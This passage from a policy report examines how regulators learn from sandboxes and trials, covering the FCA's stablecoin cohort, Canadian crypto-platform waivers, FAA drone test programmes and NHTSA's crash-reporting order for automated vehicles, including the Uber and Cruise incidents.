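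An innovation office can tell a firm whether it needs a licence, because the answer depends on the law and not on customer data. Finding out how long transfers to South Africa would take, or whether customers would save more, required a test, because the answers depend on how a product performs and how people behave. A regulator could save a good deal of money by sorting applications this way before it opened a sandbox. The FCA has moved in this direction by refusing firms that don't need a live test.

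### The regulator as sponsor

Allen doubts that regulators learn well even from the tests that do need customers. Part of her argument is the selection problem, and she adds that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing among applicants. The rest of her argument concerns what happens to the regulator.

A regulator that gets most of its information from an industry tends to adopt the industry's views, even without bribery or bad faith. This is called cognitive capture. Allen argues that it is worse in a sandbox, because the agency has chosen a particular firm, is helping it, and bears some responsibility for how it does. The agency can end up promoting the firm. Complicated technology makes this more likely, because staff without technical expertise have to rely on the firm's explanations.

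She expects that the same loyalty will keep knowledge from spreading, because regulators who want "their" firms to succeed may not want to share what they know with regulators testing rival firms. She cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the danger, attributing it partly to financial agencies failing to discuss risks that cut across their jurisdictions.

Allen gives good reasons to expect capture but little direct evidence that it has happened. The British record is mixed. The FCA rejects nine applicants out of ten and has imposed safeguards that cost firms money, which is evidence against capture. However, its 2017 indicators of success are close to what a sponsor of start-ups would choose. The FCA also does not share proposals outside the authority unless the firm consents or the law compels it to. It is reasonable to offer start-ups this confidentiality, but it leaves outsiders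 dependent on the FCA's own account of what it has learned. In the cross-border trial, the difficulty Allen describes was the separate eligibility criteria. She reports no sign that the regulators were hiding information from each other.

Her objection that sandboxes roll back consumer protection is also weaker for the British scheme than for others, because it relies on small licences. The strongest reply to her wider doubts would be a rule that a regulator changed because of what it found in a sandbox. Singapore's health ministry did this with telemedicine. The best documented British case in finance dates from June 2026.

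### A stablecoin rule

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money at a fixed value. To keep the promise, the issuer holds a pool of backing assets. If too much of the pool is hard to sell quickly, a rush of redemptions could force the issuer to sell at a loss.

The FCA therefore proposed that issuers that held a wider range of assets, such as longer-dated government bonds, should keep a minimum share of the pool in core assets, meaning short-term deposits and short-term government debt. To calculate the minimum, the issuer would forecast the largest daily redemption over the next 14 days, add a cushion, and divide the total by the value of the pool. The cushion would be based on the issuer's worst forecasting error in the past 180 redemption days, multiplied by a factor that depended on how good its forecasts had been.

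In November 2025 the FCA invited stablecoin issuers to try out the proposed rules in a special sandbox cohort. It chose four firms from 20 applications, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* page on the cohort. The FCA said beforehand that the findings would help shape the final rules. Testing was due to begin in the first quarter of 2026, and the FCA published the final rules that June in *Crypto Regime* (2026).

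The FCA dropped the forecast from the formula. An issuer now has to keep in core assets either 5% of the pool or the largest share of it that customers redeemed on any one day in the past 180 redemption days, whichever is higher. It must hold another 5% in bank deposits that it can withdraw on demand. If the pool is worth £100 million and customers redeemed 8% of it on the busiest day, the issuer needs £8 million in core assets and £5 million in on-demand deposits. Because the new formula uses only past redemptions, the FCA made issuers recalculate it on every redemption day instead of every 14.

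It is unclear how much of this change was due to the sandbox. The four firms had told the FCA that forward-looking calculations might weigh more heavily on smaller issuers. But respondents to the public consultation had made similar complaints, and had added that new issuers would lack the history to forecast from, so the FCA would have heard the objection without any tests. On the other hand, 52% of the 41 responses on this point supported the original approach and only 31% opposed it, so agreement from firms that had tried to apply the rule may have made a difference. In explaining the change, the FCA cites the firms' opinion of the calculation but gives no figures from their tests.

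This is still a better result than the sandbox produced in its first years. The FCA said in advance what the tests were for, published a decision that refers to them, and changed a specific formula. The four firms worked within permissions and registrations they already had, so nobody relaxed a rule for them. The cohort was a trial of a new rule, and experiments of that type had usually produced scientific knowledge in the study by Bischoff and colleagues.

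Cases this specific are rare in the FCA's own accounts. In *Innovation Insights*, the FCA credits Amplifi, a firm that uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer, with contributing to a 2025 consultation and to consumer research, but does not say what changed as a result. The FCA has learned a lot about individual companies from two hundred firms testing different products under different conditions, but their results are very hard to combine. It plans to run more themed cohorts, because firms that test the same policy at the same time provide evidence that it can compare. It opened one on climate risk in October 2026.

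### Canada's crypto platforms

Canadian securities regulators relied heavily on a sandbox to decide how to treat online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets. Existing law already prohibited much of what the platforms did, so the platforms had good reason to apply. The regulators used existing powers to waive or modify rules for individual firms, and attached conditions to each waiver. Sarro's *Sandbox Fictions* traces what happened next.

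The waivers did some good. The greatest danger was that a platform's managers would steal or neglect customers' assets, as the 2019 collapse of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX had shown. Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, credits the regulators with reducing this danger.

The regulators did less well with other risks. Sarro found that they tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when customers had already suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction. A sandbox is meant to reveal unfamiliar risks while they are still small. Despite close contact with the firms, the regulators mainly noticed what they already knew how to look for, which fits Allen's argument about expertise.

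The temporary relief also lasted for years. Firms formally left the sandbox, but the regulators kept supervising them through individual waivers. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the regulators' umbrella body, kept a public list of these decisions until December 2023. AngelList, a website for investing in start-ups, received its first decision in October 2016 and amended versions in 2018, 2019 and 2023. The trading platform Wealthsimple Digital Assets received decisions in 2020, 2021 and 2023. The last expired on 1 January 2024, the day a new one took effect for Wealthsimple Investments.

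In a manuscript dated January 2025, Sarro reported that 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers. The waivers' conditions sometimes differed, and the regulators had not publicly explained why. The public also could not rely on the written conditions, because in 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated stablecoin trading on the platforms even though their own public statements suggested that the conditions forbade it.

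Renewing a waiver has some merit, because crypto markets changed quickly in those years and a regulator can amend one firm's conditions much faster than it can write a general rule. The amended decisions may well contain much of what the regulators learned. But a new competitor or a customer would have to piece the policy together from separate decisions, and could not tell whether a difference between two platforms' conditions resulted from evidence, bargaining or an oversight.

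The longer a platform operates under a waiver, the harder it becomes to let the waiver lapse, because the prohibition would then apply again to a business that holds many people's savings. Sarro asks when the law should require regulators to replace individual waivers with general rules, and who should monitor a product after it leaves the sandbox. Both questions should be answered before the first firm enters, while a regulator can still refuse a firm without putting existing customers' assets at risk.

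## From test data to rules: drones in the United States

The United States has also governed a new industry, commercial drones, through individual waivers for years while promising to replace the waivers with a general rule. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees all flights in American airspace. The hardest question is how to handle flights beyond the pilot's sight. A company that delivers parcels or inspects pipelines saves little money if a pilot has to keep every drone in view, but a pilot who cannot see the drone also cannot see a helicopter heading towards it. The FAA barred routine flights of this kind but allowed some case by case, through waivers and trial programmes, partly to learn how to permit them safely.

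The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Transportation Department's inspector general have both traced the data from the test flights to the people who write the rules. They found plenty of data but much less analysis.

### From the first test sites to Part 108

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up six test sites where companies and public bodies could try out drones in ways that the ordinary rules did not allow. The FAA later added a seventh, and in June 2016 it issued its first general rule for small drones, known as Part 107. Anyone with a remote pilot certificate could now fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds without asking the FAA first, if they flew it by day, below 400 feet, within their sight and not over people. Operators who want to fly in ways Part 107 does not allow must apply for a waiver or an exemption, as GAO's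 *Drones* (2023) explains.

A presidential memorandum of October 2017 created the Integration Pilot Program, in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies on more complex flights. When the programme ended in October 2020, the FAA opened a successor, BEYOND, which was meant to move the industry from waivers to established rules.

A proposed rule for routine flight beyond the pilot's sight finally appeared on 7 August 2025, in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). It would become Part 108 of the aviation regulations. The trade journalist McNabb (2025), in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, notes that Congress had told the FAA to publish the proposal by September 2024. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

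Until a final rule takes effect, the old prohibition still applies to anyone without an individual approval, so drone companies, like the e-scooter firms, have a reason to press for a decision.

### Fifteen thousand logged flights

GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) draws on the test sites' flight logs and on interviews with FAA officials, staff from all seven sites and 18 of the sites' users. The sites logged 14,917 test flights between April 2015 and December 2018. Annual flights peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018, partly because Part 107 let operators run simple tests without the special permission that triggered logging. Many test flights therefore went unlogged, although staff at some sites said that the remaining tests were more complex.

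The log was a good basis for analysis because it recorded any accident or incident and how long each flight lasted, so accident rates could be calculated. It also recorded whether the drone went beyond the operator's sight. FAA officials told GAO that they could in theory combine data on accidents and lost control links with the type of drone and the time of day to find out which flights carried more risk. In 2016 the FAA intended to analyse the data for trends by September and share the results. Three years later it still had no plan for the analysis, though officials were considering one.

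GAO found that the FAA had used data from the test sites directly in only a few cases. The FAA had developed a noise standard with data from a university research project at one site, rather than from the flight log. It also planned to use the log, among other evidence, to decide one company's application to deliver packages.

FAA officials said that they had concentrated on meeting the requirements of the 2012 law, which were to establish the sites, set standards for flights there and send Congress a report on the findings when the programme ended. That report, the only analysis the FAA had a legal duty to produce, was originally due in May 2017. Because the due date was tied to the end of the programme, it moved to December 2023 when Congress extended the programme twice. A fixed date for interim findings would have avoided this delay.

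Money was another obstacle, because the FAA did not fund the sites' general operations. They relied on users' fees, state funds, research grants and contracts. Officials told GAO that federal budget law prevented the agency from directing research at the sites, or demanding research data beyond basic operating and safety records, unless it paid for the work. The sites' customers therefore chose what to test. They often chose subjects that the FAA cared about, such as equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, but the FAA could not order a test to fill a gap in the evidence without paying for it.

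The FAA did learn from the sites in less formal ways. It held monthly calls with their staff and met them in person twice a year. It had also given them permission to fly small drones in uncontrolled airspace nationwide, at first up to 200 feet and later generally up to 1,200 feet. After seeing the sites maintain an acceptable level of safety under this permission, officials gave other operators broader permissions too. Experience changed the FAA's decision in this case, but the decision relied on officials' judgement, and GAO reports no accident rate to support it.

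The sites also helped companies prepare individual applications. An insurance company spent more than a year at the Virginia site building its case for flying over people and beyond the operator's sight. The work involved dozens of experiments, including some on what to do if a drone lost power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA approved such flights for claims inspections in sparsely populated communities across the country. To write a general rule, the FAA needs to know which of the insurer's precautions would also work for other companies, which requires comparing many such cases.

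### A report that missed its readers

The Integration Pilot Program began in May 2018 with ten lead participants. A mosquito control district in Florida dropped out for lack of money, and the other nine carried out more than 21,000 flight operations with their partners, according to GAO's *Drones*. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the programme had advanced drone operations but had not fully met the expectations of participants and industry. It blamed weaknesses in planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation, and said that staff turnover and poor coordination between FAA offices had frustrated participants.

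In 2021 the FAA set up a committee to recommend a rule for flight beyond the pilot's sight. Its members included drone companies, local and tribal governments, academics, privacy groups and traditional aviation associations. They were the obvious readers for the pilot programme's results, but the FAA did not publish the programme's final report until 17 December 2021, 14 months after the programme ended. The committee finished its own report in March 2022. It said it had not received the pilot programme's report and so could not take the lessons into account. FAA officials told GAO that the review of the programme's report had been slow because it involved people outside the agency.

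An earlier report might not have helped much. GAO's auditors had difficulty finding the lessons in it because no headings or labels marked them.

### Six steps from experience to a rule

GAO divides a lessons-learned process into six steps. An agency should:

1. *collect* data and information;
2. *analyse* them, looking for root causes, to arrive at lessons that lead to recommendations;
3. *validate* the lessons by confirming that they are accurate and working out where else they apply;
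4. *document* them in a database or other electronic form that people can search;
5. *share* them with those who could use them;
6. *apply* them, after deciding whether they deserve the resources.

Nothing in the list is specific to aviation, so the list would also suit a learning period for AI. Validation is easy to overlook. If a site in the Alaskan winter reports that a sensor works well, the FAA still has to check whether the report is right and whether the sensor would also work well in a Texas suburb.

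In 2023 GAO compared four FAA activities with the six steps. Two were finished pilot programmes, the Integration Pilot Program and a trial of air traffic services for low-flying drones. The other two were BEYOND and the FAA's reviews of Part 107 waiver applications.

| Step | The two finished programmes | BEYOND | Waiver reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse | Partly | Partly | No |
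| Validate | Partly | No | No |
| Document | Partly | Partly | No |
| Share | Partly | No | No |
| Apply | No | No | Partly |

The waiver reviews are the largest missed opportunity in the table. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests. It approved 3,492 and denied 10,712, mostly because applicants had left out information. A proper application describes the proposed flight, its hazards and the precautions against them, so the FAA had thousands of safety arguments on file and its decision on each.

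The FAA studied this material mainly to measure its own speed. It tracked how many days reviews took, how many applications it had reviewed, approved or denied, and how complex the reviewed ones were. When GAO asked for data on individual applications, officials said extracting them would be very difficult. Staff recorded whether a flight needed a formal safety risk assessment, information that would have identified the most instructive cases, but they entered it in a notes field that the database could not search.

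In its defence, the FAA can point to its *Waiver Trend Analysis*, a web page last updated in July 2022. FAA staff compared successful and unsuccessful applications for flights beyond sight and over people, and found that many applications were no more than two sentences long. The page tells applicants how to make a better case. But an application describes only what an operator intends to do, and the people writing a rule also need to know how the approved flights went.

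Waivers may have contributed more to an earlier rule. In January 2021 the FAA allowed flights at night, over people and over moving vehicles without a waiver, under certain conditions. Officials told GAO that they had based the provisions for flights over people on lessons from approved waivers. They produced a document saying so but could not show which lessons they had used, or how. The claim is plausible, since operators had been seeking waivers for some of the flights the rule allowed, but outsiders cannot check it.

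In April 2024 the FAA adopted a written procedure that included all six steps. When GAO checked in March 2026 whether the FAA was using it, staff were analysing lessons that applicants submitted through a web portal, but they still did not analyse the agency's own waiver reviews for lessons. Only the FAA can compare what happened across all the sites, because each applicant can report only on its own.

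GAO's work suggests that such an analysis is feasible. *Transforming Aviation* (GAO, 2026) examined applications for flights beyond the pilot's sight to see how operators proposed to avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights. Most relied on receivers for ADS-B, a system through which many crewed aircraft broadcast their position. Cameras, microphones and ground radar were less common, although the FAA had approved each at least once. This simple finding shows rule writers which technology most of the existing experience involves.

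### Beyond the pilot's sight, within someone else's

BEYOND started with eight of the nine governments from the previous programme. By the end of its first phase in 2024 it had recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight, according to *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, Unmanned Airspace's account of an inspector general's audit released in June 2025.

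Almost all of these flights had a visual observer, a person posted to watch the sky for other aircraft. McNabb reports that when the auditors checked, the programme had recorded a little over 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, and fewer than 763 of them, under 2%, had no observer. Even if none of the flights without an observer had an accident, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their accident rate at about one in 250. In the FAA's parallel partnerships with drone companies, operators made 85,753 flights, 94% of them beyond the pilot's sight and all with an observer.

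This matters because the flights the industry most wants to make have no observers. Observers cost money, and a delivery company that has to post them along its routes loses much of the benefit of automation. To judge safety, the FAA needs to know whether a drone can avoid a small plane when nobody is watching either of them. Flights with observers can provide some evidence on this if someone records each aircraft the observer saw and whether the drone's equipment also detected it. A count of completed flights provides hardly any, because the observers may have prevented accidents that would otherwise have happened.

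The FAA wanted more flights without observers, and one of BEYOND's targets was for each lead participant to complete eight such flights in a month and then increase the number. Three of the eight lead participants partly met this target, and one achieved such flights on a scale that could grow. Overall, participants met only one of the programme's six operational targets. All of them cited immature technology and the lack of a traffic management system for drones, and four said that the targets did not suit their aims. These complaints are useful evidence because they suggest that the equipment, as well as the rules, was holding up progress.

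The flights were also less varied than their number suggests, since two participants flew 95% of those beyond the pilot's sight. Tens of thousands of flights from two programmes can provide much better evidence about local conditions there than about the rest of the country.

Some of the records were wrong. The FAA had listed one operator's flights as having a visual observer, but the operator told the auditors that it had used none. Whether a flight had an observer is the most important detail, and the true number of flights without one may therefore be higher than the FAA's figure. For another operator, the FAA and the lead participant disagreed on how many flights had taken place. The auditors also found several operators listed under the wrong programme. FAA staff entered much of the data by hand, and the agency said it was buying software to automate the work.

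The FAA also stopped collecting data on the social and economic benefits of drones and on communities' reactions to them, although BEYOND was supposed to measure both. Its rulemaking team had decided it no longer needed the benefit data. Ending the collection of data that nobody will use is sensible and spares operators some work. But only a programme run with local governments could easily measure local support, and the inspector general was concerned that the FAA would not know how far affected communities accepted the flights.

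The FAA has since simplified the rest of its reporting. It cut the number of data collections from 25 to six after asking its rulemaking and exemption teams what they needed, according to its *Supporting Statement A*, a filing that seeks approval for the forms. Operators now send monthly totals for each approval or drone instead of listing every flight. They file a separate report when a drone strays outside its permitted area, or when a problem requires a response but is less serious than an accident or incident. The FAA expects about 15 operators to file 75 of these anomaly reports a year.

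Monthly totals are enough to calculate how often anomalies happen, but they are less useful for finding out why. If ten of twelve control-link losses happened at night, night flying might be dangerous, or most flights might have taken place at night. The old test-site log could have shown which, because it recorded each flight. Monthly totals can do so only if operators break them down by the relevant conditions.

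However, the FAA seems to be using these reports more than it used the test-site log. It says it has used them to work out how often anomalies occur and which types are most common, to judge whether operations could be repeated and expanded, and to evaluate different precautions. Most of this analysis stays inside the office that manages the programme. Other FAA offices can ask for a cleaned version without company names, but the FAA treats that version as proprietary too. As with the British sandbox, confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check the regulator's conclusions.

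### What the FAA got better at

The inspector general found that the handling of waivers and communication about them had improved significantly during BEYOND. Approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The average time to certify a drone delivery company as an air carrier fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024, the FAA for the first time allowed several companies to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace over North Texas, using a shared traffic management service.

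By October 2024 the FAA had issued only 190 waivers from the small-drone rule for flight beyond the pilot's sight, to 134 operators, so the 26,870 approvals must include many that are not such waivers. The inspector general's total also covers exemptions and air carrier certificates, and McNabb does not explain how the auditors counted the approvals. The number of waivers still grew quickly, more than fivefold between October 2024 and December 2025 if GAO counted them in the same way.

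Faster approvals probably mean that FAA staff learned something. Reviewers who have seen many applications know which precautions are adequate and which questions to ask. But approvals could also be faster because the FAA became more willing to accept risk, and neither account of the audit gives accident rates that would help to distinguish these explanations. Unwritten knowledge is also easy to lose, and changes of programme manager affected seven of BEYOND's eight lead participants.

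Better waivers can make a general rule seem less urgent, at least to companies that already have a waiver. They also take up experts' time. The case-by-case system is still growing. In April 2026 the FAA published a notice explaining another kind of waiver, which Congress had authorised in 2024 as an alternative to some exemptions.

### How much of this reached the proposed rule

Under the proposal described in the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, operators with small fleets, lighter drones and a limited range of activities would need only a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Package delivery, crop spraying and aerial surveying could qualify. Higher-risk operations would need a certificate. Manufacturers would test their drones against standards agreed by the industry, and the drones would have to carry lights and broadcast their identity.

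The government says the programmes helped shape these rules. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026), data from BEYOND's first phase "informed" the coming rule. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) credits the Integration Pilot Program with "paving the way for scalable regulations". The department's announcement does not name a provision that the data changed, and neither does the FAA's list of how it has used BEYOND's flight and anomaly reports.

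Five weeks before the proposal came out, however, the inspector general had found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data to inform its rulemaking. Both accounts could be true, because people who had spent years reviewing waivers may well have helped to draft sensible rules without anyone having analysed the flight records as a whole. The department's claim is still much less specific than the British financial regulator's account of how its stablecoin formula changed.

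The connection is easiest to trace in the requirement that drones detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA has a lot of relevant experience with this, because every applicant for a waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight has to explain how the drone will do it. The usual method is to listen for ADS-B signals, but gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly at low altitude in many places without broadcasting them. A drone that relies only on these signals will not detect such aircraft. Groups representing private pilots told GAO that drones would be safest with a second sensor. Others in the industry pointed out that extra equipment adds weight, which creates its own safety problems.

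Waiver flights could help to settle this argument by showing how often drones met aircraft that were not broadcasting, and how often a second sensor detected those aircraft. After the first round of public comments closed in October 2025, the FAA reopened the comment period to ask for more views on right of way and on electronic conspicuity, meaning whether aircraft make themselves detectable by signal. The FAA could also have consulted the records of operators it had already approved. In March 2026, GAO found that the agency was still not analysing its waiver reviews for lessons.

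BEYOND's second phase will also come too late to shape the proposal. In August 2026, a year after the proposal, the department announced that the FAA would add up to eight lead participants, doubling the size of the programme. The new members may fly at a wider range of sites than the first phase covered, and their flights are more likely to inform later amendments. On 3 December 2026 the final rule was under review at the White House, and operators still needed individual approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight, about twelve years after the first test sites opened.

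## Compulsory incident reporting: autonomous vehicles

American drone regulators received tens of thousands of flight records and analysed few of them. Regulators of driverless cars started with much less, because for several years the federal government only invited companies to describe their safety work. Since 2021 it has required them to report crashes or face fines. Companies were testing on public roads both before and after the change, so comparing the two periods gives some idea of how much compulsory reporting adds to what is learned from testing alone.

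The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for new vehicles and can make manufacturers recall defective ones. The states decide who may test automated vehicles on their roads. NHTSA distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

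### Voluntary statements and a death in Arizona

In September 2017 NHTSA published guidance that listed 12 safety topics, such as cybersecurity and crash protection, and invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering them. Developers could test vehicles without publishing an assessment or getting NHTSA's approval. Two years later, most had not published one. The published assessments described designs and intentions but gave NHTSA no regular data on crashes or miles driven.

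In December 2016, Uber started testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such permit.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time it changed the classification, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.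 The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before braking to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

The investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. They recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission with a plan for managing risk, and that experts review each application. They wanted NHTSA to require the self-assessments and evaluate them.

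Some of these problems were visible without crash data. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. An official reviewing an application could have asked how one person would stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg died, so the state had the power to intervene.

### Counting disengagements in California

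California passed a law allowing tests in 2012 and issued its first testing rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering a service to the public. Thirty-six companies now hold a permit to test with a driver.

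Every year, each company testing vehicles had to report its mileage and disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the California DMV warned against it. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

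Suppose one company tests in the middle of San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. They do so 20 times in 10,000 miles, and only two of those cases involve a real failure. A second company tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to wait, and records two disengagements in the same distance, both of them real failures. The second company's disengagement rate is ten times better, although both systems failed equally often and the second had easier roads. It could improve its rate further by telling its drivers to wait even longer. An inattentive driver like the one in Tempe would also improve a company's rate until there was a crash.

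The California DMV ended disengagement reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had lobbied for the change, which is a reason to look carefully at what replaced the reports, but the DMV's objection is sound. Another weakness was that companies did not have to file the reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, so the data stopped at about the point when members of the public began to ride.

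California's collision reports were more useful. Companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report any crash that caused an injury or any property damage. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, researchers who analysed the early reports found that in most crashes another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, usually when the test car was stopped or nearly stopped. This raised the question of whether the test cars were braking in ways that human drivers did not expect.

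### The federal reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The main federal vehicle safety statute already let NHTSA demand reports from anyone, so it did not need a new law. It amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025.

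The order now names 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. Private owners have no duty to report. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets one of these conditions:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
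| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or an unproven claim in a lawsuit. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely faces a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

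Earlier, stricter versions of the order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that agency staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies got in touch immediately about noteworthy crashes anyway. Five days seems reasonable on that evidence. The change to monthly reporting is harder to defend. Companies used to have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. Since 2025, companies with nothing to report have sent nothing, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

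Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation early in 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept it but reduced the reporting burden. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objects that a Level 2 car can now crash badly enough to need a tow truck without anyone having to tell NHTSA.

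NHTSA publishes the reports every month. The public files include the company, the vehicle model, the month, the road conditions, the damage and a written account of the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account, the software version, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. These are the items outside researchers most need to work out which software failed and why.

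### The missing miles

The order does not require crash reports to include how far the cars have driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or mileage. When NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect the reports in 2026, several organisations proposed additions to them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects adding mileage, on the grounds that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can request mileage when it investigates.

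This is a fair account of the order's purpose, since a single crash can reveal a defect. But without a company's total mileage, NHTSA's staff cannot tell from the reports whether its crash rate is rising or its fleet is growing. A company that runs its own fleet could add up its monthly mileage with little effort. Collecting the mileage would be harder for driver assistance in millions of private cars.

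Some cars with driver assistance automatically notify the manufacturer of a crash, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer can have more reported crashes simply because it is better informed. Driverless fleets usually record crashes in detail, so their reports are more complete.

Three or four full-time analysts could read all the reports. NHTSA expects 9,574 a year and estimates that three quarters of them take 15 minutes to review and the rest two hours, which comes to 6,582 hours and about $708,000. This covers only the first reading, and a proper investigation takes much longer. The estimate may be too high, because NHTSA expects more than 5,500 of the reports to concern automated driving systems, while the California State Assembly counted only 927 crashes in the year to mid-2026. In either case, the first reading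 costs very little compared with what the companies spend on development.

### From crash reports to recalls

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The DMV soon stopped the company's driverless tests. NHTSA investigated and found that a tiny rounding difference could cause a diagnostic check to falsely detect an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car had crashed within 2.5 seconds of such a shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled all three affected vehicles.

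This is a good example of learning from a single event. It also shows why the order covers the 30 seconds before a crash. A rule limited to crashes in which the system was still driving at impact would have missed this one. NHTSA kept the 30-second period in 2026, partly to allow for the handover between the system and a human driver.

Larger recalls followed. NHTSA investigated hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after rear-end collisions. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled and corrected the software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen checks on drivers' attention, after a long investigation of crashes involving its Autopilot driver assistance.

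It is difficult to say how many of these recalls would have happened without the order. NHTSA also uses complaints, news stories and direct contact with companies, and the California State Assembly traces the Cruise braking investigation to complaints. NHTSA says that reports on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations, but it does not list which reports relate to which recalls.

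The order also does not cover dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025, and Waymo recalled its software that December. NHTSA's investigation began with a video of one incident in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin supplied many more cases. In 2026 NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

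### Cruise leaves out the dragging

In August 2023 another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise to run a paid robotaxi service throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no lesser penalty, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

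On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the regulators the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm also found that staff had known about the dragging but had not pointed it out, and criticised the company's adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first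 written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA for its incomplete reports. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution.

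These penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to carry passengers in driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

Regulators soon discovered Cruise's omission because several agencies were asking about the same crash and could compare what they had heard. A single regulator relying on the company's account might have taken much longer to find it.

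### What California now requires

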